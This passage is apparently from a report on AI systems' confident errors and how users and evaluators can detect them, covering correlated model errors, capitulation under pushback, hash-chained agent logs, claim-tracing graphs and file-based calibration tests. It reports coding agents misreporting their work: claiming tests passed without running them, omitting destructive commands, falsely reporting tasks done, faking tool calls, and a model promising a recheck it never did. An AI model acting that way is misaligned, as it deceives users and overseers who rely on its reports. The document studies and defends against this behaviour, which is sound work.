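| 0.43 | 58.0% | 18.0% | 76.3% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |

The two middle correlations come from the data-room study, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. When six laboratories' models searched the full folder, the average correlation between pairs was 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 under the provisional regrading. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47% were missed by at least four of the six under the original grading and 14% under the regrading. The correlation is positive under both gradings, but Sánchez warns against treating either set of figures as the true size of the effect.

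Other studies have found even stronger correlations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three leading models from different providers as judges of other models' responses. The judges were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges were each right 92% of the time on verdicts with two options, and their errors were independent, 99.2% of their shared verdicts would be right. At a correlation of 0.56, only 94.9% would be right, so a shared verdict would be about seven times as likely to be wrong.

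A question about a timeout has many possible answers, so two models that are both wrong may give different values. Agreement would then be stronger evidence that they are right. With a correlation of 0.43, 97% of shared answers would be right if models that were both wrong gave the same answer only 10% of the time, compared with 79% if they did so 87% of the time.

Models may tend to make the same mistakes, at least on multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on one large collection of results and 60% on another. These rates were about double the baseline or more. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

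Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors* found more agreement on errors between models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that it made little difference whether the judges came from one provider or several. A small comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found 15 science questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got wrong. They gave the same wrong answer to ten of them, about twice as many as expected by chance.

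Majority voting has the same weakness. On the questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best single model scored 90.5%, but a user would have to know in advance which model that was. Voting can work well when models make different mistakes, which *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) treats as the decisive condition. It found that agreement among independently trained models can identify correct answers better than a model trained to grade reasoning steps.

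One way to account for shared errors is to give agreement less weight. Elahi and colleagues convert each confidence c to log-odds, log(c / (1 − c)), add the two values, multiply the total by a factor w between 0 and 1, and convert it back to a probability. With w = 1, two confidences of 70% give 84.5%, as in the example with independent errors. A w of about 0.82 gives the 79.9% in the table, and about 0.69 gives 76.3%. Elahi and colleagues found that this discount improved calibration, but choosing w requires questions with known answers.

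Assistants can agree on a wrong claim about a file because they share a source of error. Two assistants that haven't opened `gunicorn.conf.py` may both say the timeout is 30 seconds because they learned Gunicorn's default in training. If a converter has turned 80 into 30, two assistants that read the same converted text will agree on the wrong value, however carefully they read it. Agreement is more informative if one assistant read the converted text and the other looked at the original scan.

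*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) describes an audit of health insurers' websites in which cases go into a queue for checking against official sources when two models disagree. Agreement isn't enough to close a case, because both models can miss a gap in the source or make the same error.

### When a user is wrong about the repository

If an assistant says a timeout is 30 and the user replies "No, it's 60", the user may have the file open. An assistant that only guessed therefore has good reason to doubt its answer, and even better reason to open the file. If the line `timeout = 30` is already in its context, it should quote the line, since the user may be thinking of another file or an older version. An assistant can therefore be right to change its answer or to keep it.

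In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave coding agents a small repository and a one-line instruction. In some scenarios, the user insisted on a false claim that the repository's documentation contradicted. Parikh compared what each agent changed on disk with what it told the user. The test covered 14 configurations: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI as complete products, and 11 models running in OpenCode, a tool that works with models from many developers.

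Each configuration gave six replies to users who were wrong. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash (in OpenCode) went along with the false claim without mentioning the contradiction all six times, while Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did. Following the instruction but pointing out the conflict with the documentation isn't counted as silent agreement, because the user can still correct the mistake.

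Six replies per system are enough to separate the extremes but not to estimate how often each system goes along silently. An agent that does so 39% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never doing it in six independent replies. The evidence that the surrounding software matters is weaker. Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed silent only half the time when it ran in Gemini CLI instead of OpenCode, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The replies also came from only two scenarios, each run three times.

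False completion was rare in the same assay. In 12 other runs per configuration, an agent could take a shortcut and report the job as done. Most configurations never did this, but Codex and Gemini CLI each did it twice. False reports were much more common in OverclaimBench, whose tasks involved far more files.

Parikh also looked for final messages that didn't match the record of commands. The agent might claim that tests had passed without running any, leave out a destructive command, or edit files and say almost nothing about it. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most configurations never did. Claude Code always pointed out the user's false claims, but its reports on its own work were sometimes unreliable.

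Documentation can also be wrong. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) studied agents whose instruction files contradicted the existing code. Its remedy is a sentence telling the agent to follow the code and to list in its final reply every inconsistency it found. In all 160 runs with that sentence, two coding agents reported the conflicts they had found. They may have missed others, but the result suggests that agents sometimes leave contradictions out because they haven't been told that the user wants to hear about them.

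### Giving way under pressure

Small models often abandon correct answers when a user merely expresses doubt. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), pushback made two models replace 42% and 43% of their correct answers with wrong ones. The same kind of pushback led them to correct only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong answers.

In larger models, dropping a correct answer and fixing a wrong one seem to be closer to equally likely. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was 3.9 times as likely to drop a correct answer as to fix a wrong one. The ratio fell to about 1 in models with 7–8 billion parameters and to 0.7 in a Qwen model with 14 billion. The study tested relatively few wrong answers, so the overall trend is more reliable than the individual ratios.

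Pushback can lower accuracy even when a model drops right answers at the same rate as it fixes wrong ones, a ratio of 1. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user challenges every one. If it drops 30% of the right answers and fixes 30% of the wrong ones, it loses 24 and gains 6, leaving 62 right. Even at a ratio of 0.7, challenging every answer lowers accuracy if more than about 59% of the answers were initially right. Users can do better by challenging only answers they have some reason to doubt.

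In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested 11 newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They gave each model a question, its own earlier answer and one line of pushback, then compared its new answer with its answer without that line. Some questions were moral judgments with no agreed answer. For others, six of the models had to follow a simple calculation through many rounds and say whether the result was above a threshold.

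On the calculations, two Claude models responded to pushback in opposite ways. Sonnet 4.6 showed new working in 15% of its replies without pushback, but in 70–91% under four of the six polite forms of pushback. Of those replies with new working, 85–94% ended with the right answer. A user stating the opposite answer fairly confidently made Sonnet abandon wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points.

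Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any working, and it abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. In one run, it worked through 54 rounds and answered correctly. When the user objected, it said it would recalculate, but it showed no calculation and gave a wrong value. A model's promise to recheck, or its claim to have looked at the configuration again, is therefore not evidence that it did so.

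How the user objects also matters. On the moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 points more often when the user stated the opposite view, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed mild doubt. Haiku 4.5 was more sensitive to doubt (22 points) than to an opposing view (13 points). A model that keeps its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" may therefore still change it when the user says "It's 60."

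Models were also about 40 points more likely to give way on moral questions where their own answers had varied across repeated samples. But they sometimes gave way even when their answers had been consistent. For the three models most affected by an opposing view, questions on which all 21 samples had agreed were so common that they accounted for about half of the total effect.

Parikh's results suggest that newer models resist pressure better. When a user insisted, for instance, that 5 × 9 = 54, the oldest third of 38 models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. But in another test, of 45 models, adding "maybe?" to a statement such as "Luna is the better choice" for a cat's name raised agreement by an average of 19.6 points over a neutral question. "Maybe" also makes the statement easier to accept, so the models weren't necessarily trying to please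 a hesitant user.

Models can be more likely to abandon a correct answer when the pushback includes a detailed argument. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing models an argument for a wrong option after they had answered an exam question correctly. Seven models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, or 30.4% when the prompt said that GPT-5.1 itself had written the argument in an earlier session. A user who pastes in one assistant's mistaken explanation may therefore cause another to abandon a correct answer. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning modes, which may have made the models easier to persuade.

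### Defending a false claim

An assistant can also stand by something it made up. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports on 32,340 replies from 14 models to challenges such as "That's baseless." The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18% and dropped or replaced it in about 17%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in only 0.8% of replies, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 40%. The study didn't score the original claims for accuracy, so a model that rarely backs down could be usually right or could be keeping false claims.

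An apology is weak evidence that the model has changed its claim. A third of the replies contained an apology, and 59% of those replies kept the original claim. A user who reads "I apologize for the confusion" has to check the rest of the message to see whether it still gives the timeout as 30 seconds. These percentages are approximate because a language model classified them, and its labels for what happened to the claim matched a human annotator's for 71% of the replies.

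A detailed explanation may make a false claim harder to correct. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answers to the calculations with text they had written. When the text contained a full and correct derivation, the model abandoned the right answer only 4–6 percentage points more often with pushback than without it. When the text contained only the final value and the verdict, the difference was 17–32 points.

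A derivation with a planted error also made wrong answers less likely to be corrected. When a user expressed doubt without stating another answer, pushback had an effect 29 or 41 points smaller, depending on the wording, if the text included the derivation than if it gave only the wrong value. Sonnet still corrected 57% and 38% of the wrong derivations under the two wordings. The researchers couldn't confirm on new problems that correct derivations make right answers more resistant to pushback, so the effect may depend on the task. If it extends to files, an invented account of what a script does could make the assistant less likely to withdraw a false claim about the script's output.

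The conversation may also make an error harder for a model to recognise. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studied models that made up claims while trying to persuade a reader about a case. The researchers later asked the models whether the available evidence supported those claims, and the models made more mistakes when they answered in their persuasive role than when they were asked directly, outside it. It may therefore help to put a doubtful claim to a model in a new conversation, together with the evidence. The models still made some errors outside the role, which is consistent with the researchers' conclusion that not every fabrication is deliberate.

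### Why an admission is weak evidence

If a user asks an agent, "Did you really read every file?" and it replies, "You're right, I didn't," the agent may just be agreeing with the user. Haiku 4.5's replies show that a model can withdraw a correct answer without doing any new work.

An agent's retraction is weaker evidence that its claim was false if the agent also often retracts true claims. Suppose half of an agent's claims to have read every file are true, and that when challenged it retracts 60% of the false ones and 30% of the true ones. Out of 100 claims, it retracts 30 false ones and 15 true ones, so a third of its retractions are wrong. It stands by the other 55, of which 20 are false. The challenge helps a little, but neither response is enough to establish whether the agent read the files.

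An admission is more useful if it includes something the user can check, such as the names of the 46 files the agent skipped. Fable 5's admission about the invented script description added little because Sánchez had already checked the source documents.

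## How users and evaluators can detect confident error

A user who can't check every claim may check only the ones that sound unsure. That works if assistants sound less certain when they are wrong, but many don't. Experiments also suggest that people are bad at spotting wrong advice on their own.

### How people respond to confident advice

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always reply "I don't know". Some participants could see answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got nearly all the questions wrong.

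When participants had no money at stake, they answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the model and 9.2% with it. In one experiment, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without the model, their average confidence was 29.6 and they got 28% right, so they were well calibrated on average. With the model, their average confidence was 75.9 and they got 10% right, which made them overconfident by 66 points.

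Participants with access to the model rarely said "I don't know". In the first experiment, that reply made up 36% of answers without the model and 6% with it. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, the shares were 35% and 1%.

Financial incentives helped only a little. In three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Going by the published averages, those with access to the model lost 36–39 cents over the six questions and those without it lost 3–8 cents, while answering "I don't know" every time would have lost them nothing.

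Because the model was nearly always wrong, these results don't show how people treat an assistant that is usually right. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment with 359 participants in which the advice was sometimes right. People followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, so they could tell the two apart only to some extent.

An AI system's certainty can affect people's confidence in their own decisions more than its correctness does. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated this confidence from 1 to 7. Their ratings were about 0.14 points higher when the system's advice was correct than when it was incorrect, and about 0.25 points higher when its certainty was high than when it was low. Both effects are small, but a user would want correctness to have the larger effect.

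The style of advice may not matter much. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several rhetorical styles of advice about whether claims were true. People became more confident after advice in every style, including styles that didn't make them more accurate.

People can also follow advice too rarely. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) knew that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they got only 49.8% right, so they would probably have done better by always following it. Explanations didn't help. After reading them, participants were more confident, but their accuracy was 48.8%. A general warning to trust AI less would therefore be wrong for some users, who instead need a way to tell which claims to trust.

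In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people became more confident when a panel of AI advisers was unanimous and less confident when the panel disagreed. Both reactions are reasonable if the advisers make independent errors, but language models often make the same errors as each other.

### Checks a user can make

A user with access to the file can check a claim directly instead of relying on how confident the model sounds. The table lists four checks, ordered from least to most effort.

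| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which files the assistant opened | A file that the assistant admits it didn't open | A false list, or a file that it opened but mostly didn't read |
| Ask for the exact line, then find it in the file | An invented quotation or a misread value | Another line or file that changes the answer |
| Ask about a detail that the file's name doesn't suggest | A guess based on the name | Parts of the file that the assistant still hasn't read |
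| Attach the file in a new session and ask again | A failed upload, or an error from earlier in the conversation | A default that the model assumes every time, or a faulty conversion |

"Which files did you open?" is a better question than "Did you really read everything?", because an assistant may answer the second by agreeing with the user's suspicion. If the product displays the assistant's tool calls, the user should read those instead. A list that the assistant writes from memory is another claim about its own work, and the agents in OverclaimBench often made false claims about their work.

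Looking up the exact line is the most useful check for a single value. The user should open the original file rather than the text that the assistant received, because an error introduced in conversion will appear in both that text and the answer. A claim that something is absent has no line to look up, but the user can ask which files the assistant searched and what it searched for. If the assistant says that nothing overrides the timeout and that it searched for "timeout", a user who knows Gunicorn would see that the search could have missed `-t 120`, which also sets the timeout.

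The third check works because some details are much easier to guess than others. Let h be the chance that the assistant has the file, r the chance that it answers correctly if it does, and g the chance that it guesses correctly if it doesn't. After a correct answer, the chance that it has the file is

hr / [hr + (1 − h)g]

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the assistant has the file, and that it answers correctly 98% of the time when it does. If the user asks for the timeout, which the assistant could guess correctly 60% of the time without the file, a correct answer raises the chance that it has the file only to 62%. If the user asks for a name in a comment, which the assistant could guess 1% of the time, a correct answer raises that chance to 99%.

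An assistant with tools may open the file for the first time to answer this question, so a correct answer doesn't show that it had read the file when it made the original claim. The user can ask it to reconsider that claim, or check the transcript to see when it opened the file.

Asking again in a new session takes the most effort, but it leaves out the old conversation, including any invented explanation that might influence the next answer. If the two answers disagree, at least one is wrong, and the user knows to open the file. If they agree, both may be based on Gunicorn's default, so it is still useful to ask the new session to quote the line from the file.

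### Receipts and tamper-evident records

An evaluator with hundreds of claims to check can't question the assistant about each one. The work is easier if each claim comes with a receipt, which is a pointer to the exact passage that supports it. For "the timeout is 30 seconds", the receipt could give the file's path and version, the line number and the text `timeout = 30`.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* distinguishes receipts from citations. A model can cite any document, but a receipt must be something a third party can check against a fixed copy of the file. Sánchez adds that the reader must have access to the document and be able to run the software that produced the receipt. A bank's auditors, for example, can't repeat a search if the search software's licence forbids commercial use.

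Many answers need more than one passage. In 22 of the 41 data-room questions, at least one part of the expected answer didn't appear word for word in any source document. That part may have been a paraphrase, a calculation or a combination of several passages. A receipt for a calculated total would have to include each number and the calculation.

A receipt also has to identify the version of the file, because someone may edit it later. *Soei* (2026), a design for recording the work of software agents, uses digests for this. A digest is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file produces a different digest. The design calls for recording a digest whenever an agent creates or uses a file. If someone has changed the timeout line since the assistant read it, the file's current digest won't match the recorded one.

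The record of events needs similar protection, since some agents have faked tool calls in their transcripts. *Soei* links each event to the previous one:

hash = SHA-256(previous hash + event)

SHA-256, a standard function for calculating digests, can link recorded events by computing each event's hash from the event and the previous hash. If someone changes an old event, its hash and all later ones no longer match. The hashes can't reveal an event that was false when it was recorded, and anyone who can rewrite the whole record can also recalculate them. An evaluator should therefore record events outside the agent's control and keep a separate copy of the latest hash.

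### Following a claim back to its evidence

A transcript may contain everything an auditor needs and still be too long to read. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) turns transcripts into graphs that an auditor can follow backwards from a claim. The software first copies the transcript and lists the messages, tool calls and results without interpreting them. A language model then groups these records into units of work, such as a command with its output, and the units into phases, such as inspection and validation.

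The model also draws labelled links between the units. A command "uses" one file and "produces" another, a change is "checked by" a test, and a result "supports" a claim. To check the claim "nothing overrides the timeout", a reviewer could follow its link to a search for "timeout" and open the search output. The reviewer would then see that the start script isn't in the output.

In one demonstration, GPT-5.5 added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. Its final message reported a passing test run. The graph showed that the first version had passed its tests before GPT-5.5 added code to handle missing points in the network, and that a separate test covered the addition. A reviewer could therefore use the graph to see which test supported each part of the work, information that the final message left out.

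Kim and colleagues call the graph an aid to auditing rather than a source of truth, because the model that builds it can group records wrongly or choose the wrong links. The risk of error grows with the length of a path. If each link has an independent 95% chance of being right, all four links in a chain are right only 81% of the time. The software keeps the original records next to the graph so that reviewers can check the links. Kim and colleagues support the method with two demonstrations, but they don't measure how accurate the graphs are or whether reviewers find more errors with them.

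Comparing a report directly with the transcript, as OverclaimBench and FaithDetector do, can reveal false claims about the work. An evaluator can also test the quality of a review by planting defects in copies of the files. Several defects make a stronger test than one. Suppose an agent skips 10% of the files but notices every defect in the rest. It will find a single randomly placed defect 90% of the time, so finding it is weak evidence of a complete review. If there are ten defects in independently chosen files, the agent will find all of them only 35% of the time.

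When an agent misses a defect, the transcript can show whether it needs to search better or to check what it reads more carefully.

### Tracing the numbers in a report

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that using a program to search for numbers misses most of the errors in them, even though numbers seem like the easiest claims to audit this way. The study examined papers from a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. One researcher labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the agents' papers by hand, and a second independently labelled 48 of those, agreeing with the first on 94%.

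Forty-five of the numbers were settings or extraction errors rather than results. The agents' files supported 158 of the remaining 211. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 did appear in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one paper gave a standard deviation as its method's error, and another gave the baseline's result as its own method's. A third reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the time in seconds that a step had taken.

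After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that about 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed in this way. They don't call the other six fabricated, because an agent may have calculated a value without saving it.

A search for the number alone can't detect misattribution. An agent that reports the timeout from a test configuration as the live server's timeout would pass, because the number does appear in the project. The researchers therefore built a three-step program that also checks the words around each number.

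1. It finds every entry in the agent's result files that matches the reported number after rounding.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper, C, with the words that label each matching entry, E. The score is |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|), where |C ∩ E| is the number of words they share and |C ∪ E| is the number of different words in the two sets together. The best entry must score at least 0.12.
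3. It repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the original only if it scores higher than all of them.

In one paper, the program certified an entropy of 0.8749 bits because the value matched an entry labelled `half_chain_entropy_bits`, with a score of 0.38. It didn't certify another claim's result of 0.1000, although that value appeared 24 times in the files. The best match was a configuration setting, which scored 0.11.

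The table compares this program with a simple search and with Claude Opus 5.5, which received the same evidence as the human annotators.

| Method | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the number | 158 of 158 (100%) | 50 of 53 (94%) |
| Program that checks the context | 78 of 158 (49%) | 7 of 53 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 19 of 53 (36%) |

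The sample contains more certified numbers than a random one would, so the program's percentages are probably too high in both columns. The adjusted estimate is that the program certifies about 35% of supported numbers.

The files supported between 57% and 72% of the numbers that the program didn't certify, depending on the sample, so an auditor who treated them all as false would be wrong more often than right. A sensible procedure is to accept the numbers that the program certifies and give the rest to a model, which can help a human reviewer decide what to read first. On claims that the researchers hadn't used to tune any method, the program and Opus 5.5 both accepted 52 numbers, and 51 of them were supported.

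Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the program on 99 of the agents' papers. It certified 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. They attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are rather than how easily the program reads each agent's files, because it certified 50% of Sol's supported numbers in the hand-labelled sample and 49% of the other agents'.

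This comparison is misleading because the sample was chosen to contain about 40% certified numbers, which pushes the two percentages closer together. If the program certified 63% of all of Sol's numbers and was right about 92% of the time, it must have found at least 58% of the supported ones, well above its estimated average of 35%. Some of the gap between agents therefore probably reflects clearer labels in some agents' files.

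The researchers recommend that agents insert values directly from result files instead of retyping them. In a report on a configuration, for example, a program could copy "30" from the relevant line and keep a link to that line as a record of the source.

### Mirage detectors and probes

A detector can check whether an image is relevant to a question before a model answers. Miah and colleagues built one using CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. CLIP divides an image into small patches and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, the detector finds the ten patches most similar to the question and averages their similarity. This average tends to rise in the later layers when the image is relevant and stays flatter when it isn't.

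The detector combines four measurements into a score:

score = 0.50 × final + 0.25 × late + 0.15 × (late − early) + 0.10 × slope

"Final" is the similarity between the whole image and the question. "Early" and "late" are the average patch similarities in the first and second halves of the layers, and "slope" is the trend from layer to layer. The system declines to answer if the score is too low.

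In the test, a quarter of the questions came with the right image and the rest with a wrong or blank one. The detector accepted 10% of the unsuitable images, which is 7.5% of all cases. It correctly classified 83.5% of all cases as right, wrong or blank, which leaves other errors in 9%. If all of these were rejections of the right image, the detector would reject 36% of right images. The true share is lower if some of them were harmless confusions between wrong and blank images.

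Adding other signals, including the answering model's own assessment of the image, improved the best result to 88.4% accuracy, with mirages in 6.4% of cases. By the same calculation, that system would reject at most 21% of right images. But it has to run the answering model first, while the basic detector can stop a request before the answering model runs.

A detector of this kind checks whether an image fits the question, so it can't show whether the model used the image. Some checks are much easier for text files, because software without any machine learning can determine whether an attachment arrived and whether it is empty. A configuration file from the wrong project is harder to detect because it fits the question just as well as the right one.

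Probes predict from a model's activations whether it used the input. Ben-Levi and colleagues' probes were 96–97% accurate on short radiology questions, but only when they compared a mirage-like response with a matching response that wasn't mirage-like. Someone using an assistant has only one response to judge. When simple probes classified one response at a time, their accuracy on the same questions fell to 75% for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where chance is 50%.

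Even those figures depend on labels that may be wrong. A model that gives the same answer with and without the image may have guessed it when the image was missing and read it correctly when the image was there. The study also left out a third model because it so rarely admitted that an image was missing, and an entire benchmark for the same reason. The results therefore don't cover some of the cases where a detector would be most useful. Probes also require access to the model's activations.

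### When repeated answers agree

Users can detect some confident errors by asking the same question in several new sessions, which requires no special access. If an assistant gives a timeout as 30 seconds in one session, 60 in another and 120 in a third, the user has good reason to doubt all three answers. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that the assistant is right, because it can repeat the same guess each time.

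Judge models are a clear example of consistent error. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, GPT-6 Astra judged each paper four times against a list of criteria and gave the same verdict all four times on 90% of the criteria. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers, and it agreed with itself 98–100% of the time when it judged a paper more than once.

The two judges agreed on only 82% of the criteria. Whenever they disagreed, at least one must have been wrong, so their average error rate was at least 9%. Repeating either judge's assessment would have revealed little of this error.

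Evaluators learn more from repeating a request if they change something relevant between attempts, such as the file's contents. If the answer stays the same when the change should have altered it, they know the answer doesn't reflect the current file, which they couldn't learn by repeating an identical request.

### Testing with the file present, absent and altered

A small test can show whether an assistant's confidence depends on the file. The evaluator writes 50 questions about files, each with one correct answer, and asks every question under three conditions:

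- **Present:** the assistant can read the original file.
- **Absent:** the request is the same, but the file is missing.
- **Altered:** the assistant can read a copy in which the relevant value is different.

Each request needs a new session so that the assistant has no access to earlier answers. The wording should stay the same, including any reference to an "attached file", because telling a model that something is missing can change how it answers. The assistant gives an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the answer format must let it report that the file is missing.

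The evaluator should ask about some values that are easy to guess, such as a default timeout, and some that are arbitrary, such as an invoice number. An altered value should be plausible but unusual. A timeout of 47 seconds works well, but the assistant might reasonably treat 9 million seconds as a typo. The evaluator should also change any comment that mentions the old value.

The next table shows made-up results for two assistants. In the altered condition, an answer is correct if it matches the altered file.

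| File | Assistant | Reports of a missing file | Answers given | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | A | 0 | 50 | 90% | 45 (90%) |
| Present | B | 0 | 50 | 90% | 45 (90%) |
| Absent | A | 40 | 10 | 40% | 4 (40%) |
| Absent | B | 0 | 50 | 88% | 17 (34%) |
| Altered | A | 0 | 50 | 90% | 45 (90%) |
| Altered | B | 0 | 50 | 90% | 33 (66%) |

When the file is present, assistants A and B look the same, and each one's average confidence equals its accuracy. When the file is absent, A usually reports the problem and is much less confident in its few guesses. B's confidence barely depends on whether the file is there, falling by only 2 points when the file is absent while its accuracy falls by 56.

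The altered condition can reveal correct answers that didn't come from the file. Suppose 12 of B's 17 wrong answers in that condition give the original value, such as 30 instead of 47. B probably answered those questions from memory in the first condition too, so up to 12 of its 45 correct answers may not have been based on the file. The transcript can show whether B failed to open the altered file or opened it and still gave the original value.

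Testing a model's calibration under one condition isn't enough. Besides the data-room test, Sánchez gave several models a simple quiz about charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol got 97.1% of the quiz right, with an average confidence of 97.9. On the full data room, its accuracy was 78.9%, but its average confidence was 97.7. Someone who had seen only the quiz results would have thought the model almost perfectly calibrated.

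An evaluator can make the test harder by adding a fourth condition that supplies a file of the same type from another project, since an assistant that reports every missing file may still mistake the wrong file for the right one.

### How many questions are enough

Even a well-designed test can give a misleading result by chance. If n claims are independent and each has a probability p of being correct, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

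√[p(1 − p) / n]

For 50 claims at 90% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or about 4 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 79% to 96%. An assistant that states 90% confidence and gets 43 of 50 answers right (86%) may therefore be calibrated. An evaluator would need 900 claims to reduce the standard error to 1 point.

Fifty questions are enough to detect a large effect, such as the fall in B's accuracy in the example from 90% to 34% when the file is absent. The standard error of that difference is about 8 points. Fifty questions are too few to rank two assistants with accuracies of 90% and 86%, because the standard error of that 4-point difference is about 6 points.

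Asking each question several times adds less information than asking new questions. The data-room test ran each of 41 questions three times, and Fable 5's accuracy fell by 11.6 points when the folder contained all the documents. Treating every answer as independent would give a margin of error of about 9 points. Sánchez resampled whole questions, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, and got a wider interval for the fall, 0.9 to 22.8 points. Answers about the same file can also be right or wrong together, so 50 questions about 50 files are better than 50 about five.

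### When the grader is wrong

Adding more questions reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a grader that makes the same mistake every time. A grader that checks for the expected text, like the one in the data-room test, can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. If the expected text is "30", it will reject "half a minute" but accept "The timeout used to be 30 and is now 120."

When Sánchez extended the data-room grader to recognise equivalent dates, abbreviations and company names, the grades for 46 answers to ten questions changed from wrong to right. A human review of 25 answers that the original grader had accepted found no mistakes, but with a sample that small, up to about 13% of accepted answers could still be wrong. Automatic regrading was too lenient in 4 of the 34 wrong-to-right changes that Sánchez reviewed.

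Grading errors can also favour particular models. On the data-room question whose expected answer included an unrequested detail, 12 of the 36 answers passed, all from three of the six models, which happened to mention that detail. Running the same program again would have produced the same unfair result.

A judge model can recognise that "half a minute" means 30 seconds, but its standards may differ from another judge's. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 regrade the 30 papers, it passed 12 on research integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The share of criteria that Opus failed was lower than Astra's by 8.6 percentage points for papers by Anthropic's models, 2.2 for those by OpenAI's and 3.8 for those by openly available models. This could mean Opus favours models from its own developer, but the differences between the groups could also be due to chance. The judges also worked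 in different software, which may explain part of the difference between their grades.

Marcoccia and colleagues planned to use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to identify participants who declined to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know" or leaving a blank. Both models were unreliable at this apparently simple task, so the researchers relied on human coding. The absent condition requires a similar judgment about whether an assistant reported a missing file or made a hesitant guess. A fixed answer format with a separate field for missing files would avoid most of this difficulty.

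If evaluators know a judge's error rates, they can correct for them. Let s be the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, u the share of unsupported claims that it accepts, and a the share of all claims that it accepts. The share of claims that are really supported is

(a − u) / (s − u)

When Opus 5.5 checked numbers in the agents' papers, it accepted 95% of the supported ones (s = 0.95) and 36% of the unsupported ones (u = 0.36). If it accepted 80% of the numbers in a similar set of reports, about 75% of all the numbers would be supported, and roughly one in nine of the accepted numbers would be unsupported. The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new reports, so evaluators should label a large enough sample of those by hand. The estimate of u comes from only 53 unsupported numbers and has a standard error of about 7 points. Changing u by that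 much moves the corrected share from 75% to 71% or 77%.
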